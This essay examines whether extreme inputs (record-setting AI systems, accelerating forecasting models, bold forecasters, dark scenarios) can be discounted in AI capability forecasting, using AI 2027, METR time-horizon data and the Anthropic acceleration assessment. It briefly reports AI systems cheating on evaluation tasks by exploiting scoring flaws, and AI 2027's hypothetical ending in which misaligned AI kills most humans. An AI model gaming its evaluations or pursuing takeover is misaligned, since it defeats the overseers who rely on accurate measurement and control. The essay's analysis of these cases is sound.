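# Whether extreme scenarios can be dismissed as outliers in AI capability forecasting

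## What the objection says and what can be extreme

AI capability forecasting estimates what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters extend trends in test scores, model the pace of research with equations, poll experts, or write year-by-year scenarios. Their forecasts can differ by decades. Much of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do whatever humans can do, and how soon governments should prepare for it.

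People often dismiss an alarming forecast because it relies on the most extreme input available: the highest-scoring AI system, the steepest equation, the boldest forecaster or the darkest story. They argue that extreme inputs are unrepresentative, so the forecast should be discounted, perhaps entirely. This is decent advice in ordinary life. Someone who plans every commute around the worst traffic jam on record will usually arrive far too early. Whether the advice applies to AI depends on which input is extreme and in what sense. Critics have meant several different things by "extreme", often while arguing about the same document.

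### AI 2027 and its critics

That document is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, a fictional American company's AI systems approach full automation of programming in early 2027, then take over AI research itself, and within about a year improve themselves into superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China steals the leading system, which tightens the race. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI systems with their own goals kill almost all humans in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and its AI systems turn out to be safe. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, said in a 2026 podcast episode, AXRP's *50*, that basically the whole team saw 2027 as the most likely single year for this takeoff,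 or close to it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were later. At publication they were 2028 and 2031 respectively, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called the central story of AI 2027 "a worst-case scenario that is unlikely to happen soon" and criticised the lack of serious analysis of any alternative. A New England Skeptical Society blog post (2026) called it "a sci-fi worst-case scenario". White House advisers criticised predictions of imminent AGI more generally. In August 2025 David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he pointed to five American companies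 competing closely at the frontier, though he allowed that the situation could change. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* pairs Sacks's remark with one by Sriram Krishnan, then a senior policy adviser, who wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

None of these people states the general rule that a forecast built on the most extreme input deserves a discount for that reason. Sacks and Krishnan made the stronger claim that events had already refuted the forecasts. Marcus comes closest. He calls the scenario a worst case, and he faults the forecasting behind it for relying on a flawed graph from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and for assuming that every exponential trend continues indefinitely. When Kokotajlo's dates moved back, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario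 has officially been postponed* described him as "known for his aggressive timelines", which is a remark about the forecaster.

Sceptics can lean on an unrepresentative case too. A commentator writing as Prinz, whom *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes, answered Krishnan that his "proof" came down to a naming decision: OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast AI system when it could have given it to the stronger one that had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If Prinz is right, Krishnan drew a conclusion about the whole field from one disappointing product. (The thought that "crazy things rarely happen", as Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts it, is a separate argument, since it needs only a low starting probability and no extreme input.)

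### Four things that can be extreme

Suppose a ministry wants to know when an AI system will be able to complete a month-long programming project without help, and an official answers 2028. A colleague objects that 2028 is extreme. What the colleague should ask for next depends on where the date came from.

The early date of 2028 may have come from a single test result, in which one AI system completed forty-hour jobs while every other recent system failed beyond about ten hours. In that case, somebody should repeat the test with more jobs and see whether the next few systems come close to forty hours. But the test results may all fit a trend closely, and the early date may come from the forecasting model, the set of equations and assumptions that turns data into a forecast. Repeating the test wouldn't help then. It would be more useful to change the assumption that most affects the date,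 for instance that each doubling in performance takes less time than the one before, and see how far the date moves.

The 2028 date may instead be one forecaster's opinion, while nineteen colleagues say 2035 or later. The ministry then needs her reasons and her track record, and it should find out whether the nineteen reached their views separately or relied on the same source. Finally, 2028 may be the year in which an analyst set a scenario about a company reaching the goal in secret. The analyst may agree that the scenario is improbable, in which case there may be nothing to dispute. The ministry then needs to consider how improbable it is, how much damage would follow, and how much it would cost to prepare.

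A measurement, a model, a forecaster or a scenario can be extreme, and a reason to discount one is not a reason to discount the others. A faulty measurement is not evidence that the forecaster has poor judgement, and a forecaster with a poor record may still describe a danger worth planning for. *AI 2027* combines measurements of existing AI systems, forecasting models fitted to them, a lead writer whose dates were earlier than Lifland's, and a story. Someone who calls it extreme could therefore be right about one of these parts and wrong about another.

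Marcus has estimated the probability of the story layer. He assumes that eight separate things must all happen, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The combined probability is 0.05⁸, or roughly one in 26 billion. It is that small almost entirely because of the independence assumption. If AI systems became excellent at AI research, several of the later steps would become much likelier. If the first step keeps its 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the steps before it have happened, the combined probability is about 1%, which is still low but more than two hundred million times Marcus's figure. The 80% is no better supported than his 5%, but the comparison shows that the multiplication can settle little until someone has argued for the inputs.

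The product measures the chance of that exact story, and any detailed story has a low probability by that measure, including one in which AI stalls in 2026 for eight specified reasons. Lifland accepts that many of the details are individually unlikely; he recalls giving the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems perhaps 10% or 20%. He also points out that a story made entirely of likely steps can itself be unlikely. Suppose a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely course for each month will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

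Marcus has a better argument about delay, which does not depend on the one-in-26-billion figure. If each step has to wait for the one before it, one late step delays every step after it. He thinks the timetable is probably too short by years, if not decades.

### Extreme values and outliers

An extreme value is the highest or lowest item in a set. An outlier is an item so far from the pattern of the rest that it probably arose in a different way. People use the words interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion in this debate.

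Suppose the six tallest pupils in a school class measure 141, 143, 144, 146, 147 and 149 centimetres. The pupil at 149 is extreme but not odd, since somebody has to be the tallest. The class will grow, so next year someone will probably break that record, and that won't be an anomaly either. If the list also contained an entry of 194, that would be extreme too, but the sensible guess would be that someone swapped the digits or measured an adult by mistake. The pupil could also have a rare growth disorder, in which case 194 would be both an outlier and correct. Calling a value an outlier is therefore a reason to check how it arose, but doesn't by itself justify discarding it.

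AI systems are like the growing class. As long as the field is improving, the newest leading system will tend to hold the record, so a forecast that uses it will usually be using the most extreme result available. The objection is sound only if something else is wrong with that result, making it like the 194 rather than the 149.

### Median, mode, mean and tail

Dates need a little more apparatus, because a forecaster who is honest about uncertainty offers many dates at once, each with some probability. That spread of possible values, with the probability or frequency of each, is a distribution. Imagine a forecasting model that a researcher runs nine times, varying the uncertain assumptions, with these arrival years for some AI milestone:

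2027, 2027, 2027, 2029, 2031, 2034, 2038, 2045, 2066

The mode is the most common value, 2027. The median is the middle value, 2031, with four runs earlier and four later. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is 2036. The two latest years, 2045 and 2066, belong to the tail, the region of unlikely outcomes, and they raise the mean considerably. Removing 2066 lowers the mean to about 2032, but it lowers the median only from 2031 to 2030 and leaves the mode unchanged.

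In this list, 2027 is both the earliest year and the most likely one, so a critic who says "you picked the earliest date" and a forecaster who replies "I picked the most probable date" can both be right. But six of the nine runs give a later year, so a date after 2027 is still more likely than 2027 itself.

Real forecasts have had this lopsided shape. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes curves from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that peaked in 2027 or at its very end and had medians in 2031. MIRI notes that the milestones did not exactly match those of *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo was evidently not alone in treating 2027 as the most likely year. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text for readability, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario",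 meaning that he gave roughly a one in five chance to events moving at least that quickly. That places the scenario well into the fast side of the distribution but far from the end of the tail. Marcus pointed out that, on the slow side, the forecasts in the scenario's own appendix left room for superhuman programming to arrive after 2050.

Confusing the mode with the median has produced bad headlines. When Kokotajlo and Lifland published new estimates around the turn of 2026, newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Independent* compared the old mode with outputs of the new forecasting model that were nearer to a median, which mixed a change of opinion with a change of statistic. Kokotajlo's new AGI median, December 2030, is about three and a half years later than the old mode of 2027, but about two and a half years later than his own earlier median of 2028. Lifland's median moved further,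 from 2031 to January 2035. By August 2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### When nobody knows the pattern

So far we have assumed that there is a pattern to compare things with. We can call a child's height of 194 centimetres anomalous because people have measured many children. Under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the right forecasting model or on the probabilities, the word "outlier" loses much of its meaning.

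If the best AI systems of three successive years can complete tasks that take 1, 2 and 5 hours, steady growth at their average rate would put the next year's best at about 11 hours. A result of 16 hours would then look suspiciously high. But the yearly growth factor had already risen from 2 to 2.5, and if it rises by another quarter, the prediction is about 16. Whether 16 is an outlier therefore depends on the forecasting model, and three earlier points are too few to choose between the two models. Lifland faced a similar problem in April 2025. Two variants of his team's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI system that outperforms human programmers. He set his own median at 2030, in part because both variants might share a poor framework.

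The uncertainty is even greater for the worst outcomes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted by its two writers in October 2026) argues that published probabilities of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated model or method, and that governments should not act on them. The writers do not extend this criticism to forecasting in general. But I see no way to limit their argument to pessimists, because a critic who dismisses extinction as an outlier needs a trustworthy distribution just as much as a forecaster who puts its probability at 10%. Their demand for reasons still stands. They write that if someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence, and the lack of an agreed distribution for alien landings would not help the person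 making the claim.

Uncertainty varies even within one scenario. The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise in which players act out the story of *AI 2027*, starting in April 2027, with programming already automated and the stolen AI system in China's possession. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the exercise starts there because it is the last moment in the story that feels to its writers "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Test scores and trends are relevant to the part before that date, but there is hardly any established pattern from which later events, including those in both endings, could deviate.

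## One AI system far above the others

When people call an AI system extreme, they are often thinking of METR's time-horizon chart, which Marcus considers flawed. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The newest system often stands far above the others on the chart, so a sceptic may suspect that the whole trend depends on it. A simple way to test this is to remove that system and fit the trend again.

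### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. The set it introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

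AI systems usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from almost certain success to almost certain failure. If t is the human time in minutes, one can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here a sets the success rate on a one-minute task, and b sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The probability of success is 50% when a equals b·log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and if b is 0.7, it is about a quarter as long.

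An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI system is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. A system with this horizon can't necessarily do a professional's whole working day, because METR's human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows it well, and because the tasks are tidier than most real work.

### Fitting the trend

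Suppose that horizons double every D days. The horizon on day x is then h₀·2^(x/D), where h₀ is the horizon on day zero. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + x/D

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. To estimate the doubling time, forecasters plot the logarithm of each horizon against the release date, find the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points, and take the inverse of its slope.

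On an ordinary chart of a doubling quantity, the newest point will nearly always look like an outlier. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, for example, the last value is larger than all the others combined, although every step follows the same rule. Only the point's distance from the trend line on a logarithmic chart can show whether it really is an outlier.

That vertical distance is the point's residual. A point also has leverage, which depends only on its date. The further the date is from the average date, the more the point can tilt the line. With n points, leverage is 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S, where x is the point's date, x̄ is the average date and S is the sum of every date's squared distance from x̄. A point's influence is how much removing it changes the line, and it depends on both residual and leverage. The leave-one-out test measures influence directly by removing each point in turn and refitting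 the line to the rest.

### Removing one system at a time

METR's January 2026 table gives values on the new task set for five AI systems released in 2025. Three come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and two from OpenAI. The last two columns below are calculated from METR's values and the release dates.

| AI system | Released | 50% horizon in minutes (METR's interval) | Distance from the five-point line | Doubling time without it |
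| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 (32–106) | 15% below | 136 days |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 (74–201) | 28% above | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 101 (58–170) | 14% below | 120 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 (117–480) | 16% above | 122 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 (170–729) | 8% below | 98 days |

The trend line through all five models gives a doubling time of about 118 days. Claude Opus 4.5 has the record horizon but lies slightly below the line, so excluding it as an extreme case shortens the doubling time to 98 days and makes the forecast faster. Removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the lowest horizon of the five, slows the trend most.

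Opus 4.5 is still an influential observation. Its leverage is 0.75, out of a total of 2 for the five points, so it pulls the line strongly towards itself and makes its own residual look small. A line fitted to only the other four points avoids this and gives 455 minutes for 24 November. METR measured 320, about 30% less, so the highest value in the table was, if anything, below the trend.

The ministry in the earlier example wanted to know when an AI system could complete a month-long programming project. If a working month is 167 hours, the five-point line reaches it in June 2027. Without Opus 4.5 the date is February 2027, and without Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is September 2027. These dates extend the line far beyond anything METR had measured, so the exact months are unreliable, but the direction of the change is clear enough. The next two record-holders did not settle which line was better.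 METR first put GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at about 6.6 hours, close to the five-point line. Claude Opus 4.6, from early February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. For that date, the five-point line gives nine hours and the line without Opus 4.5 gives nearly 13.

Measurement error in the top point is a bigger worry than its rank. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true value were 729, the five-point doubling time would be 79 days; if it were 170, the doubling time would be 188 days. Someone who distrusts the measurement therefore has good reason to widen the range of forecasts in both directions, not only towards later dates.

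The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, and even more on the starting date. When METR replaced its old set of 170 tasks with the new one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although both calculations used mostly the same AI systems. On the new set, METR got 89 days for the period since 2024, while its series going back to 2019 gave about 196 days. Arguments over whether to include one record-holder can distract from these larger choices.

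### When distrust of the top score is justified

There is reason to doubt a high score when something went wrong in producing it, and METR's own documents describe several ways this can happen. The most serious is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. To find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system sometimes fails. As a system approaches the top of the range of task lengths, very few such tasks remain, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours.

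Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The five-point trend line from 2025 gives about 13 hours for early April, which is well inside the interval. METR's measurement is therefore no evidence that Mythos broke the trend, but it doesn't rule out a large break, since 55 hours is more than four times the trend line's value.

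AI systems can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring to pass a task without doing the work. An evaluator can count that run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and the choice affects the horizon. In June 2026 METR reported three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored cheating, and did not consider them robust. Choosing one of them because it fits a fast or slow forecast would be a mistake.

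The calculation can also contain mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when there are few data. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* from the same month. If it had lowered only Opus 4.5 in the table above, and by the full 20%, the five-point doubling time would have risen from 118 to 136 days, which is as large a change as removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

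Some errors affect every system but barely change the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since an error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. If all the horizons are too high by the same factor, correcting them lowers the line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 118 days, a factor of 2.3 would move a forecast date by less than five months. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope and that can't be tested with the public data.

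The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time hardly made tasks harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All five horizons in the table are above 30 minutes, so this hardly affects the example. But METR's trend since 2024 starts with systems such as GPT-4o, at around five minutes, and passes through the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of its speed may come from the uneven scale.

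### Whether Mythos was a one-off jump

Because there were so few long tasks, people looked for other evidence about Mythos. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. AI systems do not all take the same tests, so Epoch puts them on one scale by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together. Anthropic calculates its own version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other tasks that an AI system carries out step by step, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. The same system can therefore rate differently on the two indexes.

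The forum post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* converted the rise in index score from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came about two months later, into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, or one every three weeks. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, this gave 87 hours for Mythos, well above the 55-hour top of METR's interval. The arithmetic is correct, but the growth rate comes from only two systems and disappears without Mythos, so the sceptic's complaint about extreme systems is fair here.

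On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line, but the next system, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 above it. A commenter on *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* concluded that Mythos had not sped up the Opus series. The commenter also allowed that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 on output from Mythos and needed that help to stay on the trend line.

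A single high score cannot show whether progress has accelerated. For example, an index might rise by 12 points a year until one system scores 6 points above the trend line. If that system was a one-off jump, its successors will stay about 6 points above the old line or fall back to it. If the pace has doubled, they will be 12 points above it after six months and 18 after a year. Both explanations fit the first high score equally well, so telling them apart requires being able to observe later systems.

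Marcus has cited the Epoch index to argue that Mythos did not mark a general acceleration. The public record gives that view some support. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis found that the highest scores had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi, who expects fast progress, accepted that public systems alone could support a case for a single step at Mythos and no other change, but argued that the case fails once Anthropic's unreleased systems are included.

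### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders first learned about those systems on 5 November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased AI systems, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR relied on Anthropic's records and did not test the unreleased systems itself.

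METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic had made about two years of earlier progress in one year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a useful date for an unreleased system was the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased systems, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. These systems provide the later data points that were missing from the argument about Mythos.

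Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's later figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer unreleased systems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Leaving those systems out therefore lowers the estimate modestly, to roughly 1.7. METR thought the newer systems made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-time jump.

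The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each system's score, but not the choice of systems or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic's AI systems were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

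A ratio can also be high because the earlier period was slow. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was a quarter faster than the index showed, the 1.9 becomes about 1.5. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included AI systems from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier systems or because Anthropic tunes its systems to tests less than other companies do. The 1.4 figure is probably the better guide for forecasting the whole field. It makes Mythos look less like an isolated event, but it doesn't support the claim that AI in general is advancing twice as fast.

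METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing used to train AI systems, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal system made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less, because a person can set up experiments much faster and still wait just as long for the results. The cause matters for forecasts because an acceleration due to AI could lead to further acceleration, as superexponential forecasting models assume, whereas hiring can't keep doubling for long.

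Readers outside Anthropic cannot check much of this. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and indicate where its conclusions depended on hidden material, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but the central estimate still has no independent check.

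METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI systems. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

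### Longer tasks and real research

METR addressed the shortage of long tasks two weeks later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems did less well on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

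Data from inside the companies indicate a similar limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these large gains, the results suggest that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time is still only a few hours, well short of the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos on its cleaner tasks.

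Naam makes the comparison at an 80% success rate. He puts the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert index scores into METR-style horizons are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while the companies' researchers already know theirs. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain fully, and he finds that it is growing. A forecaster applying METR's results to real research should therefore expect shorter horizons and perhaps slower growth. This correction applies to every AI system on the chart, so excluding the highest one is no substitute for it.

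## A forecasting model whose assumptions produce the extreme result

Even with better measurements of AI systems, forecasting when companies will fully automate programming would require assumptions about how the trend will continue, how far it has to go, and how much AI will speed up its own development. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, two of those assumptions together moved the date by more than four years.

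### The settings behind the 2027 date

In *Timelines Forecast*, an appendix to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The definition also requires that the company be able to run thirty times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as the best engineer.

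The simpler of their two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon and extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the length of task that a superhuman coder would have to handle. The forecasters gave the ranges in brackets an 80% chance.

| Setting | Lifland | Jurkovic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) |
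| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month–1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours–2 years) |
| Chance that each doubling takes less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress once the coder exists | 8.5 times (2.5–40) | 5.5 times (2–20) |

Lifland thought that a system able to handle six-month projects in a real company could probably automate large coding projects. He raised the requirement to ten working years of 2,000 hours each on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than those in a real company and the people it times are slower.

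If the doubling time stays constant at 4.5 months, going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. Jurkovic's target needs 9.9 doublings, or 45 months. The method then adds about four months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal AI systems are better than their released ones.

Lifland put more weight on the other method. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, then adds separate guesses of how long it would take to close each remaining gap, such as coping with large codebases or working without feedback. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own numbers for the same inputs. The medians were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch, so the choice of inputs alone moved the median by up to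 five years.

### How the horizon becomes infinite

When the doublings speed up, Lifland and Jurkovic make each one take 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the one after that about 3.6. If the first takes T, the total time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, which puts an infinite time horizon at around December 2028. That date depends on T and the 10%, but not on the starting horizon or the target.

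The appendix described this rule in words, without an equation. In June 2025 a blogger and computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked the equation out. With H₀ as the starting horizon and t as the time since the start, it is approximately

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/10T)^6.6

At t = 10T the formula divides by zero. Beyond that point it raises a negative number to a fractional power and returns complex numbers, which can't be task lengths.

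titotal acknowledges that a formula can fail outside its range and still be useful inside it. Lifland's target of ten years falls inside the range, since the curve reaches it after 37 months. But by then the curve's approach to infinity already dominates the calculation, and the last few doublings take about a month each. Raising the requirement to 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range, would add 31 months to the forecast if the doubling time were constant, but adds only four on the accelerating curve. Even if the AI systems of March 2025 had managed only 15-nanosecond tasks, the accelerating curve would reach ten years in 45 months, while a constant doubling time would take almost twenty years to get there.

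A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, which mixes accelerating and constant growth. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Lifland replied that anyone making such a change should also adjust the other settings. He thinks the case for accelerating growth is stronger at long horizons, so a forecaster who starts from nanoseconds should give accelerating growth a much lower probability. This reasonably answers the nanosecond test but not the 1,200-year target, where the horizons are very long and a 120-fold increase in difficulty still adds only four months.

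The forecast depends far more on the assumed 10% reduction in time per doubling than on either endpoint. With Lifland's target, the wait is 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and 28 months if it takes 15% less. The original forecasting model included no uncertainty about the 10% or the 15-minute start. A graph published beside the scenario used a different figure, with each doubling getting 15% easier.

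### Two kinds of acceleration

In the forecast, AI systems also speed up AI research as they improve, so progress accelerates even when the time-horizon doublings don't speed up by themselves. The simulation measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, with half coming from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's median case, the pace of that half grows exponentially from about 1.1 times its 2024 level at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. The overall pace at the end is the average of 8.5 and 1, or 4.75 times the 2024 pace. Over the whole period, this acceleration shortens the wait for the superhuman coder by nearly half.

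AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which introduced the group's new forecasting model, gives the dates that the time-horizon method had produced at Lifland's median settings. The right-hand column below lists these dates, and the left-hand column lists the dates from the same settings without the research speed-up.

| | AI does not speed up research | AI speeds up research |
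| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant doubling time | mid-2031 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | mid-2028 | January 2027 |

A date as early as January 2027 depends on both accelerations. Removing either delays the coder by about a year and a half, but removing both delays it by about four and a half years. Someone who tested the assumptions one at a time would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

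The table also shows why the label "exponential" was misleading. Even the exponential case in this forecast speeds up, whereas a reader would naturally take the label to mean METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart. In Lifland's preferred method, the research speed-up mattered more than the shape of the time-horizon curve, and titotal found that without the speed-up the median was four years later.

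To check the speed-up, titotal ran its formula backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The simulation's formula set the present speed at 1.1 but did not fix the 2022 speed at 1.

### Why growth might accelerate

The conceptual argument for shrinking doubling times is based on how people learn. Someone who can do a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas moving from one-day to two-day tasks may require more. A note in *AI 2027* suggests that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each of those steps is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the 10% reduction per doubling matches that judgement, but it isn't based on a measurement.

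Titotal doubts this reasoning, particularly for AI systems. An amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. The training data also contain far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

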